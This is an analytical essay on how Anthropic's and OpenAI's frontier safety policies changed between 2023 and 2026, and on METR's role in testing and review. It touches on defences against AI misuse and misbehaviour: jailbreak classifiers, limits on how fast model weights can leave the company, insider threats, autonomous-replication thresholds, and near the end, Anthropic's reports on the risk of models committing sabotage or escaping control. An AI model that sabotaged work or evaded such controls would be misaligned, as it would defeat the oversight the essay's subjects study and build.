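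Anthropic backed up the classifiers with slower checks on past conversations, payments to outsiders who report universal jailbreaks, and a procedure for closing new gaps within days or weeks. Testers found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it has found remedies for them. The classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions.

Anthropic introduced more than 100 security controls, many of them already standard at careful companies. For example, an employee who needs access to a model's weights must get a second person's approval, which expires automatically. A more experimental control limited how fast data could leave the systems that hold the weights, which are very large files. If, hypothetically, the weights took up one terabyte and the limit were ten megabytes a second, a thief would need about 28 hours to copy them, giving security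 staff time to notice. In May 2025 the limits were preliminary, and Anthropic expected to lower them over time. Security and related work occupied 5.2% of its staff, just inside the 5–10% that its policy had anticipated.

Anthropic therefore changed its practices as well as its written policy. But its safeguards were ready when it released the model, so the episode did not test whether it would hold back a finished model if they weren't.

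### Karnofsky's account from inside

The best evidence on what Anthropic would have done without the policy comes from Karnofsky, who began advising the company on it about a year after its adoption and joined full-time in January 2025. In February 2026 he wrote that, for the uses the classifiers cover, Anthropic had made its models more resistant to jailbreaks than it would have without something very much like the policy.

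He also explained that researchers gave priority to the classifiers largely because the policy put pressure on them to stop jailbreaks. After that, people across the company had to build the classifiers into products, keep their cost down, deal with customers whose legitimate questions they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling the models ran the same checks. Many of these people had other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a publicly declared goal, and the Responsible Scaling Officer met regularly with the departments involved. Karnofsky thinks that otherwise only some teams would have cared and the defences would have been weak.

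Because the report on the safeguards was public, when colleagues proposed to loosen something, Karnofsky often heard the objection that they would have to explain the change in the next update. He was still uncertain whether resistance to these particular jailbreaks was worth all the effort Anthropic put into it.

Karnofsky thought the policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to build up its security staff and skills faster, which he thought was good. But it also drew effort towards protecting model weights, especially through the limits on outgoing data, and perhaps away from many small, dull improvements that would have protected the company against a wider range of threats. Staff disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even a technically sophisticated employee with authorized access should be unable to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considered unrealistic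 in the time available. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thought Anthropic probably met even without the limits on outgoing data.

The policy worked worst for the next level, ASL-4. Anthropic had not specified it in detail, but Karnofsky says that people generally took it to require protection against state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching the corresponding capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have such protection by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or limiting the use of models so severely that the effect would be similar. The goal was too remote to organize work around, and the urgency that had preceded ASL-3 disappeared.

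It also put pressure on the company's judgement. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it would have to stop or slow down, which would badly hurt the company and, Karnofsky thought, do the public little good. He described "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls. Habryka had feared something similar in 2023, that a company bound by its promises would find it harder to be honest about risk.

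Karnofsky's account is good evidence of how the policy operated, because following these decisions was his job, he names the mechanisms, and he reports failures of a design he had helped create. It is weaker evidence of what would have happened without the policy, which he could not observe either. He is also an Anthropic employee whose family has a financial stake in the company, and he was defending a new policy that he had led. His main lesson was that companies respond well to ambitious but achievable goals and badly to unachievable ones. Both the success with jailbreaks and the trouble with ASL-4 fit that lesson rather neatly.

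Anthropic's own updates partly support the last point. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. This confirms that the judgements had become difficult, but gives no evidence on whether staff felt pressed to decide them one way. Outsiders would need the internal test reports and the discussions around them to check that.

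### OpenAI's first "High" model

OpenAI reached the same point two months after Anthropic. On June 18, 2025, its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "High" level in biology, according to Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025). A model at this level can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI was already stepping up its tests and adding precautions.

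In July OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks such as collecting data and booking travel for users. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first product OpenAI had classified as High for biological risk. Like Anthropic, OpenAI chose to be cautious without proof. It wrote in *ChatGPT agent*, the product's safety documentation, that it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could help a novice cause biological harm. The outside evaluator SecureBio had tested the model's biological capabilities and attacked its safeguards, according to AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent*.

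AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* pointed out that OpenAI could previously argue that its models were safe because they were not capable enough to be dangerous. For ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI also had to rely on its safeguards, so a flaw in them would matter much more. AI Lab Watch also noted that the agent did about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, although OpenAI had not treated o3 as High. Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* reported that the agent did appear riskier than earlier models on some tests. The classification seems to have depended on judgement at least as much as on test scores.

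*Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI for classifying the model as High without definitive evidence. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated the reasoning version of GPT-5 as High, according to its *GPT-5* documentation. Its *GPT-5.6 August update* shows that by August 2026 it was treating its GPT-5.6 models as High in both biology and cybersecurity.

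Anthropic and OpenAI, which had similar frameworks, thus took similar precautions in the same field within about two months. The frameworks may explain this, but both companies also faced the same warnings from biologists and the same damage to their reputations if a customer used a model to make a weapon, and OpenAI could simply have followed Anthropic. A developer with an equally capable model and no framework would make a better comparison, but by mid-2025 the leading American developers all had at least a draft. The closest contrast is xAI, which dropped its draft thresholds after Grok 4 had exceeded them, so writing thresholds down was clearly not enough to make a company keep them.

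The evidence best supports the view that the companies would probably have addressed biological misuse anyway, and that the policies made them do it earlier and more thoroughly. METR contributed indirectly, by helping to supply the policies' if-then form. The knowledge about biology came from others, including SecureBio and the consultancy Deloitte in Anthropic's case.

### Anthropic's revisions and lapses

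Anthropic revised its policy three times between October 2024 and May 2025. The October revision changed the most, and it was partly a response to the company's first year of trying to comply.

| Version | Old rule | New rule | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Specified tests decide whether a model has reached a threshold | Anthropic must make a case that the model is far enough below it | Fixed tests may miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
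| 2.0 | Full tests every three months, or after a fourfold gain in effective compute | Every six months, or after the same gain | Three months forced staff to put frequency ahead of quality |
| 2.0 | Tests must leave a sixfold safety margin | Staff make informal forecasts of further progress | The science cannot yet support a precise margin |
| 2.0 | A detailed list of ASL-3 safeguards | A result to achieve, such as robustness to persistent misuse | Anthropic can adapt as it learns about risks and safeguards |
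| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next level before developing models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level | Capabilities do not come grouped in neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | The threats at this level do not warrant it |

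Version 2.0 also required Anthropic to notify the US government if a model needed more than ASL-2 protection, which answered one of IAPS's criticisms, and to protect employees who reported violations. Version 2.1 added a threshold for models that could substantially help a state's weapons programme.

With version 2.0 of its policy, Anthropic published a list of its lapses. It had finished its latest round of tests three days late. It had replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without updating the policy, although an ambiguous passage might have required an update. Some tests had omitted basic techniques for getting a model's best performance, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. In one field, Anthropic had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin. It judged that all four posed minimal risk.

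The lapses do seem minor, and few companies volunteer such a list. But in three of the four cases, Anthropic then loosened or dropped the rule it had failed to follow. It doubled the testing interval and removed both the specified tasks and the margin. It responded to the fourth lapse, the incomplete tests, mainly by promising to keep better track. Anthropic's reason for each change is plausible. The margin, for instance, had always rested on a guess. But together the changes suggest that Anthropic found it easier to change its policy than its practice when the two disagreed.

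I have found no equally specific admission from OpenAI.

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, but a shorter review does not necessarily breach its policy.

Critics read Anthropic's revisions less charitably. An article published the day Anthropic activated ASL-3 was titled *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*. "Quietly" is only partly fair, since Anthropic explains most changes in a public change log. In 2023, though, it had promised to define ASL-4 before training any ASL-3 model. Version 2.0 required the new thresholds only before deployment, and its log did not list this among the notable changes. Five months later, in version 2.1, Anthropic announced that it was dropping the commitment. That version did set thresholds beyond ASL-3 before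 Claude Opus 4 came out, but left the ASL-4 safeguards for a future update.

The change in how the policy treats insider threats deserves the most suspicion, because Anthropic made it in the same month as the activation. Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has or can request access to the systems that process the weights. It argued that the biological danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, which is more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft, and that only a few employees could steal the weights. Anthropic overlooked that a single thief could publish them, and then anyone could run the model without classifiers. It may still be right that such a theft is unlikely, but Karnofsky's remark that the stricter standard was unrealistic in the time available suggests that Anthropic also wanted a requirement it could meet by the release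 date.

### OpenAI's new framework and the competitor clauses

OpenAI replaced its 2023 framework on April 15, 2025, three months before it first used the High classification. It changed much of the framework but still promised to halt further development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards.

| Old rule | New rule | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Four levels of risk | Two, High and Critical | The lower levels played no part in its operations |
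| Persuasion is a tracked risk | OpenAI deals with it outside the framework | It does not meet the framework's definition of severe harm |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons are tracked risks | They are subjects for research | Nobody can study them fully without classified information |
| Tests at every doubling of effective compute | Automated tests before each covered release, with deeper studies where needed | It releases models more often, sometimes without major new training |
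| No allowance for competitors | OpenAI may lower its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparable model without them | Such a release raises the risk in the world and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve |

OpenAI also weakened its promise to evaluators. In 2023 it said independent third parties would audit its test results. In 2025 it promised outside tests of a model's capabilities only if it decided a release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible".

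Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the allowance for competitors and of the change on persuasion, which made a mandatory test for the ability to spread disinformation voluntary. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said that to use the allowance, it would have to rigorously confirm that the situation had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

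These conditions require more disclosure than METR's original escape clause, which did not require a company to tell the public, but they limit the company less. Suppose a competitor releases a model that can help novices make a known pathogen and gives it almost no safeguards. Anyone who wants that help can now get it, so OpenAI could truthfully say that lowering its own safeguards adds little risk, and they would only need to stay slightly better than the competitor's. The clause can be defended on the grounds that expensive safeguards protect few people once attackers have an alternative. That is sometimes true, but the clause lets the least careful developer set the standard for everyone else.

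Anthropic had made a similar allowance six months earlier, in a footnote to version 2.0. In 2023 it had refused to count other companies' models as part of the existing risk, and it still judged capabilities against a 2023 baseline. Under the footnote, however, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangered the world, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger and put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate. Its previous exception had covered only extreme emergencies, and Anthropic did not mention the broader one in its list of notable changes.

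### What happened to the autonomous-replication threshold

The limit on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) is the best place to look for METR's lasting influence on the rules, because METR researched ARA and Anthropic had consulted METR about the tests. Under Anthropic's first policy, a model that passed three of the five sample tasks counted as ASL-3 and needed stronger safeguards.

In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". A model now reached it by completing a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours, the same length as before. Anthropic would then test the model further, report on its progress, and aim to have ASL-3 security in place or nearly so, but no safeguards followed automatically. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold to work with while it learned more about the threats, and now believed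 capabilities at this level did not require ASL-3.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.0* (2024) added a threshold for automating AI research. A model could reach it either by doing all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic or by speeding up progress so dramatically that one year brought as much as two had before. Anthropic estimated that effective compute had been growing about 35-fold a year, the product of 4.2-fold growth in computing power, 2.8-fold from better algorithms and threefold from improvements after training. Two years' growth in one would therefore be 35², or roughly 1,000-fold. *Version 2.1* (2025) split the threshold in two and kept the checkpoint for autonomous capabilities, as did version 2.2.

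OpenAI also weakened its rule on autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA). Its 2023 framework had covered ARA under "model autonomy", with levels that could block a release. In April 2025 OpenAI split that category, keeping self-improvement as a tracked risk and making ARA a subject for research, because it said it did not yet understand the threat well enough. If a model has this ability, the only response the framework lists is to make ARA a tracked category again. OpenAI also defined ARA narrowly, as replication that causes severe harm without using capabilities it tracks elsewhere. A model that spread by hacking would presumably fall under cybersecurity instead.

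These changes can reasonably be defended. The first tasks were placeholders, METR expected companies to revise their policies, and a model that can finish a day's programming may be far from able to survive on its own. The practical loss at Anthropic may also have been small, since it adopted ASL-3 security in May 2025 because of the risk of biological weapons. But METR had wanted tests to give warning some way before models became dangerous, and that warning offers much less protection if it only obliges a company to test further instead of acting.

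The ARA threshold was a binding trigger at Anthropic for thirteen months, and there is no record of any model crossing it. Anthropic kept using the underlying measure afterward, describing the checkpoint by how long a task would take a human expert, much as METR does in its best-known tests.

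## February 2026: Anthropic withdraws its pause commitment

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced its policy with a complete rewrite, version 3.0, and withdrew its promise to stop training or releasing models whenever it lacked the safeguards they needed. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, saw no plausible way to have the next level's safeguards ready in time without a pause, though Anthropic was not facing one at the time.

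### One promise becomes two lists

Version 2.2 required Anthropic to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low whatever other companies did, apart from the footnote that allowed for careless competitors. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has two lists instead. One lists what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors. The other lists what it thinks every frontier developer would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to doing unilaterally.

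| Capability | Nearest rule in version 2.2 | Anthropic's own plan in version 3.0 | Recommendation to the industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 safeguards | Keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes a catastrophe by individuals or small teams significantly more likely |
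| Helping expert-backed teams to make new weapons far worse than COVID-19 | Safeguards beyond ASL-3, never clearly defined | Extend ASL-3 protections to more uses, and advise governments on the most worrying threats | The same argument for well-resourced attackers, probably with security against states |
| AI systems with the opportunity to sabotage important work | No separate threshold | Describe the systems, the monitoring and the risk in public reports | A strong argument that the systems will not commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier |
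| Automating AI research | A case that misalignment risks are under control, then security against states | Pursue published safety goals and report on them | A strong argument covering users, state-backed thieves, insiders up to the chief executive, and the models themselves |

Anthropic gave up promises about future models but did not lower any safeguard already in place. The most important of these promises was security strong enough to stop a state from stealing the weights, which is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, describe this as a change of baseline. Anthropic used to start from a high standard, which it might lower if competitors did not match it. It now starts from a lower standard and will raise it if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

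Williams and Freund also list some less prominent losses. Anthropic dropped the threshold that required it to make its case about misalignment once a model could do a junior researcher's job, and kept only the higher threshold for research. It also removed nuclear and radiological weapons and a reference to cyber operations from the policy without explanation.

The recommendations are more demanding than the old rules in one respect, which is that Anthropic thinks outside bodies should decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. This is closer to what Campos and Mowshowitz wanted in 2023 than anything in the earlier versions, but Anthropic is recommending it to governments and the industry and has not submitted to such oversight itself.

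### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix on competitors contains what is left of the pause commitment. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

In the first case, Anthropic has such a model or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second case, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. If a competitor merely has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to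 match it but will not necessarily delay.

Suppose Anthropic has a highly capable model and two competitors are a few months behind. One has excellent safeguards and the other has published nothing about its own. The first promise does not apply because the competitors are too close, and the second does not apply because Anthropic lacks evidence about one competitor's safeguards. This situation seems much more likely than either of the two Anthropic covered. Karnofsky thought that the appendix signalled intentions more than it solved any coordination problem, and that its benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small.

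### Roadmaps, Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap in place of the old safeguards for future models. The Roadmap lists goals it considers ambitious but achievable. According to Anthropic, the first version's goals included experimental research into much stronger security and in-house testing that would find more jailbreaks than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Another goal was to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or other AI systems.

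Anthropic does not have to delay a model if it misses a goal, but it must report whether it met its goals. It says it will try not to weaken a goal just because it cannot reach it. Karnofsky expected embarrassment, annoyed managers and poor performance reviews to create pressure to meet the goals. He compared the old policy to running five kilometres aiming for the world record, when aiming for a personal best would produce a faster time.

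Anthropic had met two of the goals by April 2. It had launched the security research projects and finished an internal report on how its data retention policies affected its safeguards. Both were modest achievements, so they are little evidence that a Roadmap can make the company make sacrifices.

The more substantial addition is the Risk Report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months. In it, Anthropic must assess the overall risk from its models and how well its safeguards work, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The reports cover all its public models, plus internal models that pose significantly more risk than those. Anthropic must disclose if a model is dangerous in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the danger from competitors' models. If Anthropic relies heavily on that comparison to justify going ahead, it must describe its competitors'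 precautions and its own efforts to get governments to act, and both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide.

Anthropic must get outside review of a report only if the report covers a highly capable model and the public version is so heavily redacted that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. Anthropic's leaders, board or trust decide whether each condition is met. If both are, at least one reviewer receives the report with only legally necessary redactions and has 30 days to comment. The reviewer may criticize Anthropic publicly but must keep confidential details secret.

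Reviewing organizations and their individual reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the individuals cannot be relatives, partners or housemates of its staff. A reviewing organization also should not depend entirely on AI companies for its income and reputation, a condition that suits a donor-funded evaluator such as METR better than one funded by fees.

Karnofsky gave two reasons for setting the trigger so late. The first was that a reviewer sees highly sensitive information and gains credibility as a critic, while the company cannot easily answer criticism without revealing secrets. The second was that suitable reviewers are hard to find, because many Anthropic employees know people in AI safety nonprofits and could become major donors to those nonprofits. He admitted that the threshold should ideally be lower and said lack of time was part of the reason it was not.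 Anthropic had already begun seeking reviews that its policy did not require.

### Four revisions in five months

Anthropic had revised the new policy four times by July. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which took effect on April 2, added that Anthropic remained free to pause in situations the appendix does not cover and "would strongly consider" doing so. Any company is free to pause, so the addition expresses Anthropic's attitude but doesn't oblige it to do anything.

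Later that month, version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a Risk Report at any time and required the Trust to approve the reviewers. This partly makes up for the narrow trigger. In May, version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons as the point where a model can replace the scarce specialists such a project would otherwise have to recruit.

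Anthropic had the most trouble with the threshold for automated research, which determines when a model counts as highly capable. In version 3.1, a model could reach it either by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost, or by plausibly doubling the rate of AI progress Anthropic would expect without AI's help. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, made the second route harder by also requiring progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress from before AI contributed much to research.

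Suppose effective compute used to grow ninefold a year, would now grow only threefold without AI's help, and still grows ninefold with it. One year with AI then equals two years without it (3 × 3 = 9), which could satisfy version 3.1. Version 3.4 would require 81-fold growth in a year (9 × 9). Anthropic argues that the threshold should mark the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that AI which only offsets a slowdown elsewhere does not show this. The argument is reasonable, but the narrower definition also postpones compulsory outside review and both promises to delay.

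In version 3.4, Anthropic also stopped giving every employee with regular clearance the complete Risk Reports. At least 200 employees still receive them, and the others get a version with a few redactions. Anthropic must now disclose each redaction in the public version.

### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky had come to think that the higher safety levels set unreachable targets and put pressure on staff to judge that models fell below those levels. He attributed both problems to a mistake in the 2023 design, which he had helped create. METR's proposal assumed that a test would eventually give a clear warning, early enough for a company to stop and convincing enough for governments to act. Karnofsky now expected a long "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either.

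His main example was biology, where even a long laboratory trial had not settled how dangerous Anthropic's models were. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly, so it cannot make a strong argument that they are safe, and more powerful models are available by the time longer trials finish.

ASL-3 safeguards were manageable enough for Anthropic to adopt as a precaution. At the next level, the same uncertainty could have required a pause of years, without evidence strong enough to persuade anyone else to join. Karnofsky thought most people would see such a pause as a false alarm, and competitors would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He believed some companies would treat a competitor's pause as an opportunity, so he did not see them as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, where each would rather stop if the others did. He accepted that stopping alone might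 be right in some circumstances, and had written a private document about them, but he doubted that anyone could define them well enough in advance to make a commitment.

He also argued that the new policy would make honesty easier. Under the old policy, staff had to conclude either that a model was below a threshold or that its safeguards were sufficient, because any other conclusion would have required the company to pause. In a Risk Report, they can state how large the risk is.

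This is a good argument about the person writing the report, but it leaves out what happens after the report is written. If Anthropic can report a high risk and continue, the report is easier to write partly because less depends on it. The grey zone is also a reason for precaution, since precautionary rules exist for cases where nobody can prove the danger. A company that waits until it can convince everyone else will probably wait too long.

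Several critics objected that Anthropic treated the lack of political support as something it could not influence. Williams and Freund thought that, by its own logic, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation. A commenter on Karnofsky's explanation wanted Dario Amodei to say publicly that a pause was possible and desirable, after years of disparaging the idea. Anthropic could hardly have changed American politics alone, but it would have a stronger case for not following its own recommendations if its leaders had promoted those recommendations more loudly.

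Karnofsky had pushed for the revision since February 2025 and wished that it had come sooner. He thought that waiting until a model crossed a threshold would have taught other companies that they could discard a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, saw some value even in the failure of the original approach. Before any government had written precise if-then commitments into law, companies had tried them voluntarily and found that nobody could set sensible thresholds years ahead.

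### An author on both sides

In 2023 Karnofsky helped METR develop and promote the policies. In 2026, as an employee of Anthropic, the first company to adopt one, he led the removal of that policy's central commitment. This was partly consistent with his earlier views, since much of his 2023 writing was about building support for regulation, and he had defended escape clauses throughout. But unlike METR, he could now act on his own interpretation of what the policies were for.

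Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and its board approves them in consultation with the trust. METR has no role in this process. It may have given advice privately, but it had no power to stop Anthropic from withdrawing a commitment that Anthropic had thanked it for inspiring. Influence over this text therefore appears to have moved with the person because of the job he took.

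Even with his job at Anthropic, Karnofsky needed a year to persuade colleagues and the board, and he may have succeeded mainly because the change also served the company's interests. Before joining Anthropic, he had been an outside collaborator of METR, not a member of its staff. The episode suggests that helping to write a policy gives an evaluator little lasting control over it, but one case cannot show what would have happened if nobody involved in the original design had joined the company.

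### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who had objected to the policies' name in 2023, thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that people should still hold the company to account for breaking a promise. He reported that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company, and that some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect the weights from state-backed hackers. He argued that if Anthropic had meant to keep its commitments only as long as other companies made similar ones, it could have written that.

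Habryka's main evidence was a 2023 exchange, which Mowshowitz reproduced in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, published in April 2026. A critic had complained that Anthropic did not make clear when it would pause. Evan Hubinger replied that the conditions were very clear and that the critic had evidently not read the policy. In 2026 Hubinger said he had claimed only that the policy stated its conditions, not that Anthropic would never change them. That is a fair reading of his 2023 reply. Habryka answered that pausing had ultimately depended on whether Anthropic's leaders still thought it was a good idea, a condition the policy had never mentioned.

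The most persuasive testimony comes from inside the company. Thomas wrote that the first version and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look much more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement that deserved criticism, and included himself in that criticism. Karnofsky also held Anthropic responsible for the impression, although he said he had seen few specific examples of people relying on it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, denied that the company was making a U-turn. That is hard to accept, because Karnofsky described the move away from implied unilateral commitments as the biggest change in the new version.

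Mowshowitz gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had to break the old rule, but he objected to the change's effect on later promises. He argued that voluntary commitments work because people get angry when a company breaks them, and that Karnofsky was treating that anger as a reason to make fewer commitments. He concluded that Anthropic should say it "intends" to do things rather than that it is "committed" to them. He promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at significant cost.

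### Whether the escape clause already allowed it

Karnofsky answered the charge of promise-breaking by saying that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had always warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. METR's 2023 proposal also had an escape clause. The clauses set conditions that can be compared with what Anthropic did.

| | METR's proposal, 2023 | Anthropic's version 2 | What happened in February 2026 |
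|---|---|---|---|
| Danger from others | Other developers' scaling poses unacceptable risks | A competitor passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen" |
| Earlier efforts | The company has exhausted every alternative, including intensive advocacy | None required | Anthropic called its work with governments a long-term project |
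| Admission | Its own scaling is no longer safe | AI systems, including its own, pose a serious overall risk | Karnofsky did not think the catastrophic risk from current systems was high |
| Effect | The company continues past its limits | Anthropic might lower its safeguards | Anthropic removed the general commitment for all future models |

Anthropic's first policy had a still narrower exception, for extreme emergencies only. Anthropic said that the conditions of all three clauses were unmet, and it did not invoke any of them. Karnofsky said he preferred not to wait until one applied, because he expected the required alarm to persuade nobody and thought staff could not work towards two incompatible plans at once.

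The clauses therefore support only the weaker claim that the promise was never unconditional. Williams and Freund make this point, which partly explains why they worried less than others about losing the promise. But the promise still applied when there was no emergency. To withdraw it, Anthropic relied on its general power to amend the policy, which it could have used to remove any commitment.

METR had asked in 2023 that companies not change their policies hastily or secretly, and on the whole Anthropic met that standard. Thomas said that many staff had been able to see near-final drafts for at least three months, and Anthropic published its reasons with the new text. But outsiders generally saw the new policy only on the day it took effect.

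### How GovAI and METR reacted

Williams and Freund disliked the revision at first but later viewed it more favourably. They reasoned that Anthropic could have kept its commitment and fallen behind, kept it and eventually used the escape clause, or dropped it openly and offered something in exchange. They preferred the last option because they had never thought a pause likely and because the escape clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk. That temptation remains under version 3.0, since Anthropic can make the same argument in a Risk Report, now with the approval of the board and the trust.

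They also thought Anthropic could have promised more without giving up much, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability level. They noted that Anthropic would still be evaluating its own work in most cases.

METR's public reaction was restrained. Chris Painter, who had helped with the original proposal, thought the change showed that Anthropic needed to put its safety plans into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with the models. He took this as further evidence that society was unprepared. He liked the emphasis on open risk reporting and on safety goals that outsiders could check. But he told TIME, in comments that Mowshowitz quoted, that he worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, where danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

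As Painter's concern shows, METR lost a threshold that would oblige a company to make a decision on a particular day. Each Risk Report can describe slightly more risk than the last without forcing a decision. A reviewer's strong objection to a report could still cause alarm, but somebody would then have to act on the objection.

METR may have minded less because its priorities had shifted. In the online discussion of the new policy, a METR staff member involved in hiring said the organization's purpose was to keep the world from being surprised by an AI catastrophe, by doing independent research on how dangerous the models are. They thought this purpose had been fairly constant, but allowed that METR might once have put more emphasis on conditional commitments.

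### What was left of METR's design

Anthropic kept four of METR's five components in some form. It still names dangerous capabilities and tests for them, although it says it cannot specify in detail beforehand which tests will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. It keeps the protections it had already built. It also publishes regular risk assessments and has a trust that can call in outside reviewers, which goes further on accountability than METR originally asked.

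The change mainly weakened the policy's response to test results. Except in the two situations in the appendix, Anthropic no longer commits to stopping after a dangerous result. It may still have some legal obligation, because signatories of the European Code of Practice may proceed only if a model's risks meet the criteria they have set for themselves. One commenter pointed this out to Karnofsky, who had written that no regulation had come close to requiring pauses. Anthropic covers such legal requirements in a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework.

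Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use Anthropic's example to weaken their commitments without adding reports or goals of their own. It remains unclear whether any did. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework three months after Anthropic's rewrite, but did so to comply with the new laws. It had added its allowance for less careful competitors ten months before the rewrite. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Google DeepMind's chief executive had recently expressed doubts, similar to Anthropic's, that one company could slow down without regulation. If other developers do loosen their promises to pause, they may be following Anthropic or may have reached the same conclusion independently.

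## What testing and reviewing changed, 2023 to November 2026

METR had no say when Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, but by then it was influencing developers by testing their models and checking their arguments about risk, with more access almost every year. The effect of this work depends on what developers did after reading the results, which they seldom explain.

### From testing models to checking arguments

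METR began with very little access, and its 2023 tests of GPT-4 and Claude were only informal pilots. METR said its priority was to develop tests that others, such as governments or companies' own staff, could eventually use. There is no sign that its results affected the release of GPT-4.

By 2025 METR was asking broader questions. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, METR tested the model and also assessed whether it, or models likely to follow it soon, posed a risk of catastrophic loss of control. METR did similar work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release in November 2025. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) described the GPT-5 assessment as a big step forward that had inspired METR to attempt the same for the whole industry. Considering later models made sense because, as METR had argued in January 2025, a model can be dangerous before its release. But METR still had to submit certain evaluation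 reports to companies for approval.

OpenAI planned to publish the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which would let anyone download the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards. A developer can't recall such a model, so the assessment before release is unusually important. OpenAI ran experiments under its Preparedness Framework to find out how dangerous the model could become, and METR reviewed the methods and made recommendations. METR later published the recommendations together with OpenAI's follow-up.

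Unlike an ordinary test, a methodology review lets the developer improve an experiment before relying on it. Publishing the follow-up also lets readers see which advice the company took, which they rarely can when the advice is private. OpenAI ran the experiments that METR reviewed partly because of its own framework. But better experiments do not necessarily change the decision about release.

### Reviews of Anthropic's sabotage reports

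In the summer of 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its models, acting on their own, would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Anthropic concluded that the risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. It described the work as practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might impose later, so the policy helped to produce a document for outsiders to review even though it did not yet require one.

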